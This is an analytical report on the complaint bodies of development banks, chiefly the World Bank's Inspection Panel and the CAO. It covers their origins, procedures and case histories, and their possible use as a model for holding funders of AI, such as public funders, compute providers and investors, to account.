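# Complaint Bodies at Development Banks as a Model for Holding AI Funders to Account

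## What lender complaint bodies are and who funds AI

A development bank is a lender, usually owned by governments, that finances roads, dams, power plants and companies to raise living standards. Most of the large ones have a complaint body, which the banks call an independent accountability mechanism. This office, inside or beside the bank, takes complaints from people harmed by projects the bank finances, and it reports to the bank's board rather than its management. In a compliance investigation, its staff examine whether the bank followed its own policies and whether any failure to do so contributed to harm. In dispute resolution, they mediate between the complainants and the company or government running the project. The World Bank set up the first such office, the Inspection Panel, in 1993. People who want to hold funders of artificial intelligence to account in a similar way can learn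 from three decades of practice, which has had mixed results.

### From the Narmada valley to Washington

In the mid-1980s the World Bank agreed to help pay for the Sardar Sarovar dam and its canals on the Narmada River in western India. It put about $280 million into the scheme between 1985 and 1993, according to the University of Kassel's *Origin and Tasks*. The number of people who would lose their homes was disputed. The Inspection Panel's *25th Anniversary Book* gives more than 120,000 for Sardar Sarovar, while opponents spoke of 300,000 across the valley's projects, most of them indigenous.

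A grassroots movement, the Narmada Bachao Andolan, fought the dam locally and found allies abroad. In 1991 the Bank's president, Barber Conable, responded to the protests by ordering the first independent review in the Bank's history, led by Bradford Morse, a retired head of the UN Development Programme. Morse's team reported the next year that the Bank had broken its own rules, for example by going ahead without a required environmental assessment. Conable's successor, Lewis Preston, then asked a task force under the vice president Willi Wapenhans to examine the Bank's operations as a whole. Its findings made it hard to treat Narmada as an isolated failure. The task force described an "approval culture" in which staff were rewarded for pushing projects through and paid too little attention to whether the Bank could carry them out or how they would affect people nearby.

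The threat came from a subcommittee of the US Congress chaired by Barney Frank, a representative from Massachusetts. The subcommittee had a say over the money that the United States, the Bank's largest shareholder and donor, gave to the International Development Association, the Bank's fund for the poorest countries. It heard testimony from people harmed by Bank projects and threatened to cut off the money unless the Bank created an accountability mechanism. The Bank Information Center's *World Bank Group has a rare chance to fix its accountability system*, a campaigners' piece from 2026, credits civil society groups and members of Congress such as Frank, not the Bank itself. The Panel's own anniversary book gives much the same account.

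There were several competing designs in 1993. Four of the Bank's executive directors, who represent member governments on its board, proposed an in-house inspection unit, which Bank staff wanted to keep ad hoc. Daniel Bradlow, a law professor in Washington, proposed an ombudsman who could make non-binding recommendations. Environmental groups wanted an appeals commission, and Udall, in *Wanted*, had asked for one with enforcement powers and access to every Bank document. The board settled on a three-member panel that could investigate and report but could not issue orders. Some directors feared many frivolous complaints, so the final text allowed complaints only from groups of at least two people in the borrowing country's territory. The board also removed the word "independent" from the Panel's formal title, though the resolution it passed on 22 September 1993 still opens by establishing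 "an independent Inspection Panel".

The torrent of complaints never came. In IPS's *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints* (2026), Bradlow and fellow law professor David Hunter, who both helped create the Panel, count 186 from 56 countries, or about six a year.

The Panel covered only the Bank's loans to governments. Two other arms of the World Bank Group deal with private business: the International Finance Corporation (IFC), which invests in companies, and the Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency (MIGA), which insures investments. Neither had a complaint body. Critics of that gap prompted the creation of the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), according to the CAO's *Beyond Compliance*. Pressure grew over another dam, the IFC-financed Pangue project in Chile, where people in the Alto BioBío were unhappy with their resettlement. In 1999 the Group set up the CAO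 to cover both arms. The CAO says its founders gave it a broader role than the Panel's, which included mediating and advising the two institutions on environmental and social questions. Its first case followed a mercury spill from a mining company's truck in Peru in July 2000. In June 2026 the Group's boards voted to merge the Panel, a newer mediation service and the CAO into one mechanism, as the World Bank (2026) announced.

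Other lenders quickly copied the idea, and by 2018 there were 17 similar bodies besides the Panel. Caliari (2024) finds that almost all development finance institutions now have one, with the International Monetary Fund (IMF) as the main exception. But some of these bodies appear to have received few complaints or none. A July 2025 copy of Accountability Console's *Independent Accountability Mechanisms*, an online register of the bodies and their cases, lists no complaints for those at Brazil's development bank, Export Development Canada and the Black Sea Trade and Development Bank, and only two for the one at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank.

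Lall, in *Making Global Governance Accountable*, coded 52 international institutions for every year from 1960 to 2018 on five kinds of accountability, including complaint procedures. Institutions adopted more accountability measures where international campaign groups were dense in their field, and the link was stronger where member governments found the work hard to monitor. Groups based in the five most powerful member states accounted for about half of the relationship. The IMF fits the pattern, since its work is hard to monitor but campaign groups are less dense in finance than in development. The sample consists of large intergovernmental organisations that donor governments already assess, so it provides no direct evidence about private companies, and an AI funder may well be one.

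### What was new

A World Bank loan is a contract between the Bank and, usually, a government, and the people affected by the project are not parties to it. Before 1993 they had to object through their own government, which in the Narmada case was promoting the dam. The Panel let them complain without going through their government. Lorenzo (2024), in *Accountability Mechanisms of Multilateral Development Banks and the Law of International Responsibility*, explains that the general rules on the responsibility of international organisations count only states as injured parties, whereas the complaint bodies give standing to the people affected.

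The Panel was also new in what it investigated. Ibrahim Shihata, the Bank's general counsel, who led the legal work on the Panel, held that it could decide only whether the Bank had followed its own policies. It could not investigate the borrowing government or impose a remedy. At least on paper, these limits meant the Bank did not have to quarrel with its borrowers over every complaint. But they left a gap, as Bradlow has pointed out, because complainants mostly want their problem solved and do not care whether the Bank complied with its policies.

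Even so, such an inquiry could lead the Bank to drop a project, as the first case shows. In October 1994 a Nepali organisation complained about a planned dam and access road on behalf of four people in the Arun valley, two of whom kept their names confidential. The Bank's management said it had followed every relevant policy. The Panel investigated and found, among other failures, that the Bank had not properly supervised resettlement. It also questioned the scheme's economics. The Bank's new president, James Wolfensohn, ordered a separate review, which judged the dam unviable, and in August 1995 he withdrew the Bank's support.

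Four more familiar institutions are easy to confuse with a complaint body.

A court can declare conduct unlawful and order compensation, whereas the Inspection Panel's *How to File a Complaint (Request for Inspection)* describes the Panel as a non-judicial body. Lorenzo describes what the lenders have accepted as answerability rather than liability. Under answerability, management must explain its actions to the people who say it harmed them, but nobody rules on whether those actions were a legal wrong. In 2011, fishing communities in Gujarat, India, complained to the CAO about a coal-fired power plant that the IFC had supported, and the CAO's investigators confirmed significant concerns about the communities' livelihoods. The communities then sued the IFC in US federal court, and the case reached the Supreme Court.

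An institution decides what its audits and evaluations examine and when, whereas a complaint begins with an outsider who says that something has gone wrong. Lall codes complaint procedures separately from audit and evaluation, and codes both separately from offices that investigate staff misconduct. An institution can have a strong evaluation function and still give the people it affects no way to complain, as is the case at the IMF.

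Lender complaint bodies most closely resemble ombudsmen, and the CAO has the word in its name. An ombudsman typically hears a grievance, looks for a settlement and recommends one. Mediation at the lenders is similar. A compliance investigation is harsher because it ends in findings about the lender's own conduct, which go to the board.

A hotline or grievance desk run by a project's own managers is different from a lender's complaint body. It may well be the quickest way to get a blocked footpath reopened or a late payment made, but its staff work for the people whose decisions are in question and have no authority to ask whether the lender should have financed the project at all. The UN human rights office makes a similar distinction in *Remedy in Development Finance* (2022), which has one annex for assessing complaint bodies and another on the wider range of lender mechanisms that can contribute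 to remedy.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

The general case for oversight by complaint is older than the Panel and comes from the study of the US Congress. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, the political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) argued that Congress, long accused by scholars of neglecting its duty to oversee federal agencies, was overseeing them by a more efficient method. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators inspect a sample of an agency's work for violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up procedures that let citizens and interest groups report problems, and then respond to those reports. Patrols use up legislators' time on work that turns out to be in order, and they miss violations outside the sample. Alarms shift much of the searching to people who already know where the problems are. Laws are also often vague, and it may take a complaint from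 an injured party to make clear that something counts as a violation.

The argument applies fairly well to a bank's board. Directors in Washington cannot visit every project site, and most of what they know about a project comes from the managers who proposed it. Korinna Horta, an environmental economist who has long investigated Bank projects, told the Inspection Panel that the board could now compare management's account with the Panel's.

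Alarms are not necessarily credible, because the people who raise them are by definition affected parties, as Bawn (1994) notes in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*. Commenting on a formal model by Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins, she writes that a source can be believable if it has spent money or effort to make its report, if it will be penalised for lying, or if the overseer knows that it wants the same things. The model also separates organised interests, which understand an agency's proposals without effort, from unorganised ones, which must spend money and time to learn how a proposal would affect them. Villagers facing a dam are usually unorganised in this sense, which is one reason campaign groups so often work with them.

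Complaint bodies also hear mainly from the people who lose from a decision. Bawn expects both winners and losers to hold more extreme views than the overseer does. On the trek to the Arun valley, Alvaro Umaña, one of the Panel's first members, met a woman carrying a load of wood who told him that she wanted to see a car before she died. She had no reason to complain about a project that would bring a road, and the Bank's withdrawal was a loss to her. This is a good argument for having professionals check each complaint before anyone acts on it, and for leaving the final decision to a board that can also hear from those who stood to gain.

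A complaint body can work only if victims notice the harm. A family that loses its house to a reservoir knows what happened, but a job applicant ranked last by scoring software may receive a refusal and never learn that software was involved. Such harm can be widespread without producing any complaints.

They must also be able to trace the harm to the funder. This is difficult even at development banks when the money doesn't go directly to a visible project. Much of it now goes to financial intermediaries, banks or funds that lend or invest it onward. *Holding new forms of development finance to account* (Park, 2019) warns that this limits the complaint bodies' ability to trace whether anyone followed the environmental and social policies. A farmer may know which company took the land but not that a public lender in Washington funded the company through an intermediary.

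Affected people must also dare to complain. Devex's *World Bank project complaints plagued by fear of reprisal* reports that Ramanie Kunanayagam of the Inspection Panel considers complainants who persist despite threats and intimidation among the bravest people she has met in her job. When the Panel looked into a resettlement project in western China in 1999, after an American campaign group had complained on behalf of Tibetans, it reported a climate of fear in which local people were reluctant to talk freely. On the logic of Lupia and McCubbins's model, danger makes a complaint more believable, since few people would take such a risk for a trivial grievance. But it also keeps most complaints from being made. The lack of cases at some offices is therefore poor evidence of harmless lending, since it could also result from ignorance or fear.

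### Who funds AI

AI funders fall into three groups, and the conditions for a working alarm differ from one to the next.

A public funder pays for AI with taxpayers' money, through grants, public computing centres or loans. In February 2025, for example, the European Commission launched InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including a €20 billion fund for very large computing centres that it calls gigafactories. Of all AI funders, public ones most resemble the World Bank, because they have published rules and answer to governments. A development bank that lends for a data centre is also a public funder, and its existing complaint body would ordinarily cover the loan.

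A compute provider supplies the chips or cloud computing on which AI systems are trained and run. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, traces one example from an Amazon data centre, which hosts the company's cloud service. That service sells computing to the surveillance-technology firm Palantir, which has held contracts with ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, since 2011. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which follows companies' human rights records, puts the largest technology companies' investment in the AI boom in the trillions of dollars. Calling a compute provider a funder stretches the word, since it mostly sells services. The word is used here because a large AI system cannot run without computing, so a company that can withdraw it has leverage over what its customer does.

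Investors and commercial lenders put private money into AI companies in return for shares or interest. In March 2025 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced a funding round of up to $40 billion led by the Japanese group SoftBank. Some smaller shareholders have pressed Amazon, Microsoft and Google for figures on their data centres' water and power use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investors push Amazon, Microsoft and Google to disclose data center water*. *Investor Advocacy on Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from SHARE, a Canadian non-profit that helps investors vote and negotiate as shareholders, treats responsible AI development as a material issue for investors. Shareholders can question companies in these ways, but someone living beside a data centre has no equivalent way to question the investors.

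The same company can appear in more than one group, since Amazon and Microsoft sell computing and also own stakes in AI developers. The kind of harm matters as much as the kind of funder. A data centre that drains a town's wells is a physical project, much like a dam, and the people living nearby can see it. Harm done with a model trained in that data centre is downstream harm, which is caused by the funded party or a user of its product. Its victims may live on another continent and never hear of the funder.

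A brief search of the web and research preprints in December 2026 found no published proposal for a lender-style complaint body over AI funders, which is weak evidence that none exists. The closest work is the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), which recommends that redress be central to responsible AI and that communities affected by AI infrastructure have formal pathways to shape decisions. It does not say that funders should run such pathways or that anyone should investigate the funders' own conduct. It also recommends that the capacity to govern AI not depend primarily on the companies being governed. That fits poorly with the lenders' model, in which the complaint body is part of the institution that people are complaining about.

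## How a complaint is handled, from filing to follow-up

The World Bank Group has two sets of rules for handling complaints. The Inspection Panel follows its *Operating Procedures* (2025), dated 20 November, and the CAO follows a 2021 IFC/MIGA policy. The merger that the boards approved in June 2026 will eventually replace both. Until then each body keeps its present rules, and the merger does not affect open cases, according to the World Bank. In July the merged body still had no written rules, as Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026) pointed out.

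The two procedures are worth comparing because they handle much the same kinds of harm differently. The boards engaged a task force to advise on the merger. It compared the bodies with each other and with those of four other development banks, reviewed nine cases, and interviewed complainants, companies, mediators and Bank staff. The World Bank Group task force's *Draft Report for Public Consultation* (2026) describes how the procedures work in practice more fully than the rules do, although the boards have not endorsed it.

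### Filing and registration

A complaint to the Panel is a letter or an email. The complainants describe the project, the harm they suffer or expect, what they think the Bank did or failed to do, and how they have already raised the matter with Bank staff. They don't have to name any policy. They can write in their own language, though translation into English may add some days, and they can ask the Panel to keep their names confidential, even from the Bank's management. The CAO is less demanding. A single person can complain to it, and its staff can still look at a complaint that is missing a detail.

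Many people who might complain never get this far. The World Bank Group task force found that people have trouble learning that the complaint bodies exist, and often do not know that World Bank money funds the project. Neither the Bank's borrowers nor the IFC's clients have to tell them. Bank management has run its own grievance desk since 2016, which handles hundreds of complaints a year, far more than the Panel. The task force takes the volume as a sign that many people are willing to deal with management directly. It would like the desk to publish more about its cases and to find out whether complainants were satisfied.

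Once a complaint arrives, the Panel has 15 working days to register it, ask for more information or turn it down. At this stage its staff check only basic points, such as whether the Bank supports the project and whether some part of it could plausibly have caused the harm. The CAO also has 15 working days, and can take up to 20 more if it needs clarification.

### Who decides to investigate

Once a complaint is registered, the Bank's management has 21 working days to respond. It must either show that it followed the Bank's policies or admit serious failures and say whether the fault was its own, the borrower's or someone else's. It can also propose remedies. The Panel then has another 21 working days to advise the board whether to investigate. Panel members usually visit the area, where they tell the complainants what management has offered and hear from officials. They consider how serious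 the harm and the possible breach are, and whether management's offer would deal with them. At this stage, they are not allowed to say whether the Bank broke its rules.

The Panel can only recommend an investigation to the board, whose directors have 10 working days to object. If none does, the investigation goes ahead. If a director asks for a discussion, the decision waits for a board meeting. The directors are supposed to judge only whether the complaint meets the technical tests for admission, not whether it is justified.

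The CAO follows a different order, starting with its mediation staff, who spend up to 90 working days, or 120 in some cases, meeting both sides and explaining the options. If the two sides do not agree to mediation, the complaint moves to an appraisal, which takes up to 45 working days and can run for 20 more. Management has 10 of those days to respond. The director general who heads the CAO then decides alone whether to investigate, and can also defer the decision, typically for no more than six months, so that management can try to settle the matter.

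Management can ask the board to review a decision to investigate, but only on the ground that the appraisal failed to meet one of a short list of technical criteria, such as considering whether the harm was plausibly linked to a breach of policy. If the board does not respond within 10 working days, the decision stands.

At both the Panel and the CAO, a case proceeds unless someone intervenes, so the two differ less than "board approval" suggests. Any director can delay a Panel case by forcing a meeting on the recommendation, and the borrowing government has a director representing it on the board. At the CAO, only a top executive of the IFC or MIGA can delay a case by requesting a review, and the request must be based on the checklist. Of the four other banks the task force examined, the Asian and Inter-American development banks require board approval, while the African Development Bank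 and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) do not.

The CAO can also start a case without a complaint when a problem looks systemic, when the harm is especially severe or when people are too afraid to come forward. It has done so eight times since 2008, which is 6% of its compliance cases, and six of the eight led to an investigation. One of them, from 2020, dealt with sexual abuse at Bridge, a chain of schools in Kenya. The Panel cannot do this, although the board can order it to investigate. The power to start its own cases could matter a good deal for a body that oversees AI funders, since people harmed by software often do not know they have been harmed.

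### When mediation comes

At the CAO, the parties choose between dispute resolution and the compliance route before anyone has looked at whether the lender broke its rules. At the World Bank, complainants learn about mediation soon after registration but cannot choose it until the Panel has recommended an investigation and the board has authorised one. A separate office, the Dispute Resolution Service, then offers mediation to the complainants and the borrowing government. Mediation goes ahead only if both accept within 30 working days, and the Panel waits for their answer.

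The World Bank Group task force and an outside review in 2024 rejected this order. It limits choice, because people who only want a well repaired must first persuade the Panel that the Bank may have seriously broken its own policies. If the harm involved no breach, they may never be offered mediation. The order can also discourage mediation, because once the Panel has said there is a case to investigate, complainants may well decide that an investigation is the better way to solve their problem. The CAO and the bodies at all four other banks let complainants choose between mediation and investigation at the start.

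One advantage of the Bank's order is that the government negotiates knowing that the board has already authorised an investigation, which begins automatically if the talks fail. At the CAO, a complaint that fails in mediation still has to pass the appraisal, and normally at least one complainant must agree to the transfer. The task force also regards the automatic transfer as bad practice and wants complainants to decide, but a community bargaining with its own government may welcome that pressure. However, the Bank's order helps only complainants whose investigation has been authorised. A new body could keep much of the benefit by offering mediation first and promising a quick decision on an investigation if the talks break down.

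The two offices also disagree about deadlines. The Dispute Resolution Service gives the parties 12 months, which it can extend to at most 18, and its staff believe a firm date pushes people to settle. The CAO sets no deadline because its staff think complex disputes can take several years, but it reviews each mediation every six months.

The task force examined two of the Service's cases, a dam in Cameroon and a city infrastructure project in Kampala, Uganda. In both, the deadline helped produce an agreement but left some issues unsettled. The parties had to keep negotiating these for months, which made the agreements harder to carry out. Two cases are not many, but they suggest that a fixed limit moves some of the delay to a later stage. The task force recommended that the parties agree their own timetable, that the head of the complaint body review progress every six months, and that talks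 lasting more than two years receive extra scrutiny.

### Three bodies at one table in Cameroon

The case in Cameroon was about the Nachtigal hydropower dam on the Sanaga River. Both the public and the private side of the World Bank Group backed the project, as did the African Development Bank, so three complaint bodies could take up the dispute. The complaint entered their procedures in July 2022. The Dispute Resolution Service, the CAO and the African bank's Independent Recourse Mechanism then ran one joint mediation, the only one of its kind since 2021.

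One set of talks was presumably better for the complainants than three, but each body had its own rules. The Service had a limit of 12 to 18 months, the CAO had no limit, and the African bank's body had a year, which it could extend if the talks were making progress. The next step would also have differed if the talks had collapsed. The Service would have passed the case straight to the Panel, the CAO would have asked the complainants whether they wanted to go on, and the African bank's body would have decided for itself whether to go on, if the complainants asked.

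The parties reached an agreement, and by March 2026 the case had moved to monitoring. The task force describes the Service's cases so far as generally constructive. In the Service's first case, however, some complainants and campaign groups objected to how it handled community representation, transparency and decisions on proposed agreements. The task force also found that coordinating three bodies took a lot of time and effort.

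When the World Bank and the IFC planned to finance a hydropower project in Bhutan together, the board chose the Panel as the only complaint body and gave complainants the CAO's longer filing period, but it called this a one-off. A large AI data centre could easily have several funders too. They would probably find it easier to agree on one complaint body when they sign the financing contracts than after someone has complained.

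### How the participants rate mediation

The CAO surveys the people who take part in its mediations, and the World Bank Group task force obtained the survey results for 23 cases from 2017 to 2024. IFC clients and complainants from affected communities both rated the process and the outcome at roughly 7 to 8 out of 10. Complainants from non-governmental organisations (NGOs) gave lower scores, roughly 5 to 7.

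The similar scores from companies and villagers are encouraging, since a mediator who favoured one side would probably have scored worse with the other. The NGOs' lower scores may reflect different aims, because an organisation that wants the lender to change its practices gets little from a settlement between one village and one company. However, the figures come from the CAO's own surveys and cover only cases in which both sides had agreed to talk, so they don't show how mediation would go with a company that had to be pushed into it.

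Participants rate the timeliness of the CAO's compliance cases lower than any other part of its operations, and some also find its mediations too long. The CAO recently cleared a backlog of compliance cases that was partly due to the pandemic.

### Investigation and findings

If the parties to a World Bank case decline mediation or fail to reach an agreement, the Panel publishes an investigation plan within six weeks. It then aims to finish the investigation within six months, though a complicated case can take longer. Management must hand over its project files and let investigators question current and former staff. Investigators may not use anything the parties disclosed in mediation, since people would otherwise have reason to hold back in the talks.

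The Panel has no authority to halt or delay a project during an investigation. If it comes across imminent or irreversible harm, it can only alert the board and senior management. Its report gives a finding on each allegation.

The CAO has a year from the publication of its appraisal to produce a draft report. Its findings are of the same kind, but it also recommends ways to repair the harm and prevent the same failure from happening again. The Panel and the Asian Development Bank's investigators may not make recommendations, while investigators at the other three banks may.

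The task force wants the merged body to have this power for both public and private projects, but advises it to recommend results and mostly leave the method to management. For example, if a project's environmental study overlooked an indigenous group's seasonal migration, the body should recommend protecting the group's access to the land it uses, not hiring a particular expert.

Complainants also learn the results in different ways. The CAO gives them at least a draft table of its findings to comment on, at the same time as it consults management, which has 20 working days to reply. The Panel shares its findings with complainants only after its report has gone to the board. They receive the table of findings and, after signing a confidentiality agreement, may read the full report at the Bank's office in their country on two consecutive working days, but they may not copy or photograph any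 of it. This is meant to prepare them for talks with management about remedies, but it is not much help to people who live far from the capital.

### The action plan and the follow-up

After a Panel investigation, management has six weeks to send the board a management action plan. It must consult the affected people and reach agreement with the borrowing government on any step that needs the government's help. The Panel can tell the board whether the consultation was adequate, but its members can return to the country only if the government invites them.

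After a CAO investigation, management has 50 working days to prepare an action plan and must explain any finding that it cannot address. The CAO comments on the plan, and the complainants can send the board their own statement. Here too, the company has to agree to any step that involves it. At both bodies, then, the party that directly caused the damage can keep any remedy that depends on it out of the plan that reaches the board. The boards approve the plans but have no say in what the investigators write.

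Management is responsible for carrying out the plan and reports to the board on progress. The two bodies differ most in how they can follow up. The CAO monitors every approved plan without asking permission and publishes what it finds. It stops when management has fulfilled its main commitments or when it sees no reasonable prospect of further action. If the plan contains no remedy for a finding, the CAO does not monitor that finding either.

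The Panel has been able to verify plans only since 2020, and has to ask the board each time. It decides whether to ask by answering eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether people need urgent redress, whether the harm could recur and whether complainants risk retaliation. It proposes a check that includes a site visit if six or more answers are yes, a check of documents if three to five are, and no check if two or fewer are. It usually asks only when management has carried out most of the plan, or when a progress report shows that little is happening. The check covers only what management promised to do, and the Bank's internal auditors handle promises about its internal systems.

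| Step | Inspection Panel | CAO |
|---|---|---|
| First check | 15 working days | 15 working days, up to 20 more |
| Offer of mediation | 30 working days, after the board authorises an investigation | Within an assessment of 90 working days, up to 30 more, before any appraisal |
| Mediation | 12 months, 18 at most | No deadline |
| Management's response | 21 working days | 10 working days, up to 10 more |
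| Decision to investigate | 21 working days for the Panel's advice, then 10 for the board | 45 working days, up to 20 more, including management's response |
| Investigation | Plan in 6 weeks, then a target of 6 months | Draft in a year, then 40 working days for comments and revision |
| Action plan | 6 weeks | 50 working days |
| Follow-up | Panel verifies if the board agrees | CAO monitors every plan |

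If nobody mediates and nobody asks for extra time, these limits add up to about 13 months at the Panel and nearly two years at the CAO. The CAO, which has greater powers, is slower on paper largely because it spends more time with the parties at the start and allows itself longer to investigate. Real cases can take far longer. In March 2020, the CAO admitted a complaint about a project in Jordan. The case went through both mediation and an investigation, and the CAO was still monitoring the action plan six years later.

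A two-year wait may be tolerable for a complaint about a dam, which will still be there when the investigators finish, but an AI developer may by then have replaced the system that people complained about. A complaint body for AI funders would need shorter time limits, or at least a way to recommend interim measures during an investigation.

### The road through Chiquitano land

A Panel investigation in Bolivia shows how the steps fit together. The World Bank is lending the country the money to asphalt 208 kilometres of gravel road between San Ignacio de Velasco and San José de Chiquitos, in the east. Work began in September 2019 and should have taken three years. On 19 December 2022, the Panel received a complaint from four leaders of organisations of the Chiquitano, an indigenous people in the area.

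The first stages went quickly. The Inspection Panel registered the complaint on 13 January 2023, and management responded on 15 February. On 17 March the Panel issued its *Report and Recommendation on a Request for Inspection* (2023), and the board authorised an investigation the same month. The Panel's investigation report followed in February 2024, and the board approved an action plan in mid-May, almost 17 months after the complaint.

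The Panel found that the Bank had broken its policies on environmental assessment, resettlement and indigenous peoples, according to Bank Information Center's *Will the World Bank provide remedy for those harmed*. The many further findings in the Inspection Panel's *Santa Cruz Road Corridor Connector Project* include some on construction damage to *atajados* (artificial ponds from which people and animals drink), compensation for land beside the road, working conditions, sexual exploitation and harassment, and the Bank's supervision.

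Management reported that it had consulted the complainants on the plan and agreed on it with the government, and promised to send the board a progress report every year (World Bank, 2024). The Bank Information Center, which supported the complainants, called the plan insufficient because it had no process for working with the affected indigenous communities. That October, Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank's lack of meaningful consultation leaves Chiquitano Indigenous Peoples in Bolivia* (2024) argued that the Panel's work means little unless the Bank commits to acting on the findings.

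The most recent evidence from the complainants' side is TIERRA's *Informe de Impactos Socioambientales* (April 2025), which covers harm to communities while management was carrying out the plan. Fundación Tierra, a Bolivian foundation, helped prepare it, and the task force later interviewed Mario Paniagua, who has worked with the foundation, as a complainant in the case. The first problem the report records is cloudy water in an *atajado*, or pond, in the community of Quitukiña. Almost a year after the board's vote, people were still reporting trouble with the kind of pond the Panel had written about. The report comes from one side and can't show how much of the plan has worked elsewhere along the road.

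A complainant in an unnamed Panel case told the World Bank Group task force that the action plan had left the communities' most important concerns unresolved. The task force notes that civil society groups often say the same.

In March 2026 management was still carrying out the Bolivian plan. The task force's list of cases shows the Panel verifying a plan for a coastal project in Togo, but no such check in Bolivia. The Bank's leverage is also shrinking. According to an undated report by IRFA Bolivia, the national roads agency put the road at 70% built with 91% of the money spent. That leaves the Bank little to withhold if the remedies don't arrive.

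## Deciding which complaints to admit

The Chiquitano complaint met the Inspection Panel's tests for admission. It came from several people in the borrowing country, the World Bank was still paying for the road, and the complainants could describe the damage. Many complaints would fail at least one of these tests, and a complaint body for AI funders that copies the tests will turn away the same kinds of people.

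### Who may complain, and about what

The board resolution that now governs the Panel (World Bank, 2025) keeps the 1993 rule that only two or more people in the borrower's territory may complain. On a strict reading, this excludes people harmed across a border. According to the World Bank Group task force, management challenged the Panel's recent decision to admit a cross-border complaint, and the dispute reached the board. A local representative can file with written authority from the victims. A representative from abroad also needs the board to agree that nobody suitable is available locally.

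One person can bring a complaint to the CAO. The only exception is that a single worker cannot complain about pay or conditions unless the problem looks systemic. CAO complainants can authorise anyone to act for them. The Panel and the bodies at the Asian and Inter-American development banks require two complainants, while the bodies at the African Development Bank and the EBRD accept one.

Requiring at least two people to sign a complaint probably stops few frivolous ones, since a determined complainant can find a second signature. The rule is hardest on people who are harmed separately. A dam floods a whole village at once, but software refuses people loans, jobs or benefits one at a time, and they may not know about each other. A complaint body for AI funders should therefore accept complaints from individuals.

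To meet the CAO's test of harm, a complaint must raise an environmental or social issue, and the project must have affected the complainants or be capable of affecting them. The IFC/MIGA policy defines harm as a material adverse effect, direct or indirect, that has happened or is reasonably likely to happen. The Panel's resolution also requires complainants to assert that the harm came from a serious violation of the Bank's own policies. The Panel says it does not enforce this requirement, but the wording may well put people off. The task force wants the merged body to ask only for an allegation of harm. That seems right, because people outside a lender can't know what its staff did or failed to do.

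To judge whether a project did harm, the Panel compares the complainants' situation with what it would have been without the project. If management promised a clinic and never delivered it, that is not harm unless people ended up worse off. This baseline would make harm hard to prove in some complaints about AI. Someone wrongly rejected by scoring software might have to show that the clerk it replaced would have decided better, and the only records that could show this probably belong to the funder's client.

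Both bodies refuse complaints about procurement, and both refuse repeat complaints that contain nothing new. The CAO also rejects complaints that are malicious or meant to gain a competitive advantage, and it passes allegations of fraud or corruption to the World Bank Group's integrity office. The Panel can examine any operational policy that applies to a project, whereas the CAO covers only environmental and social policies. Privacy and discrimination would probably count as social issues, but a new body should name them in its rules to avoid disputes.

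### Whether to go to management first

The Panel admits a complaint only if someone has already raised the problem with management and management has had a reasonable chance to respond. The CAO asks about earlier attempts to resolve the problem after it has admitted the complaint. If the complainants have not tried to settle the matter with the IFC or the company, the CAO offers to pass the complaint on. If they decline, it records their answer and continues with the case.

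The Panel defends its rule by describing itself as a mechanism of "last resort", meaning that people should exhaust the alternatives before it admits their complaint. It also fears that, without the rule, it would be flooded with cases that the Bank's grievance desk now handles.

The task force disagrees, pointing out that complainants can already leave the grievance desk at any time, so the Panel is not a last resort even under its own rules. Most comparable lenders no longer treat their complaint bodies as last resorts, though the Asian Development Bank is a partial exception. The task force also does not expect many users of the grievance desk to move to the Panel just because it becomes easier to reach.

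The CAO's caseload supports the task force's view that simpler tests need not bring a flood of complaints. In the 2026 financial year the CAO, which has simpler tests, had a staff of 43 and 46 open cases, 18 of which it was only monitoring. The Panel had ten cases, and the Bank's separate mediation service had four. The CAO also covers a different set of projects and follows every action plan, so its tests explain only part of the difference.

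The Panel's rule has some merit, since management can sometimes fix a small problem in weeks while a formal case takes a year or more. The African Development Bank and the EBRD keep most of that benefit while asking less of complainants. Their complaint bodies ask people to describe their efforts with management or explain why they made none. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the body can suspend the complaint and refer it to management for 45 days. The task force recommends a similar rule for the merged body, with fear of retaliation as an acceptable reason for not approaching management.

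An outside review urged simpler tests in 2024, but the board's 2025 resolution left them unchanged. According to the World Bank's announcement, the boards have promised that the merged body's policy will follow a principle of "non-regression", but they could keep that promise without improving access to the Panel's side of the work. Bretton Woods Project complains that the task force's final report became public only after the vote, so campaigners could not check beforehand what had changed since the draft.

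### Before approval and after the money stops

The Panel accepts complaints about a project that management is still considering. The CAO instead passes such complaints to the board and management. Early complaints are valuable because a project costs less to change before it is built. For this reason, Bank Information Center's *Key Standards to Preserve Under an Integration*, which otherwise mostly prefers the CAO's rules, recommends that the merged body adopt the Panel's timetable.

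For projects that the board approved on or after 8 September 2020, people can complain to the Panel for up to fifteen months after the loan closes. For older projects, the Panel stops accepting complaints when the loan closes or the Bank has paid out 95% of it. The CAO can also admit complaints for up to fifteen months after the IFC or MIGA leaves a project, but only in exceptional circumstances. The complainants need a compelling reason for not filing earlier, and the CAO must consult management first.

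A cut-off has a practical justification. CAO (2026), in a report on the action plans it monitors, explains that further monitoring requires a funder that is able and willing to act, typically through a continuing financial relationship with the client. The task force calls cases after the lender's exit some of the CAO's most difficult. But a deadline that starts when the lender leaves lets the lender influence when people lose the right to complain. An investor in AI can sell its shares quickly, and a model may do its worst damage years after the investor paid for its training. For AI funders, a better rule would start the deadline when people could reasonably have discovered the harm, with a longer outer limit so that cases eventually close.

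### Money that passes through another lender

A complaint about a company financed by an intermediary must pass three further tests at the CAO. First, the company's project must fall within the scope of the IFC's financing. If the IFC bought shares in the intermediary or gave it a general-purpose loan, that scope covers the intermediary's business broadly. If the contract restricts the money to a purpose such as small-business lending, only projects that serve that purpose count. Second, the intermediary and the company must have a "material link", which the CAO judges from the type, size and duration of the financing between them. Third, there must be signs of a plausible link between the company's project and the harm.

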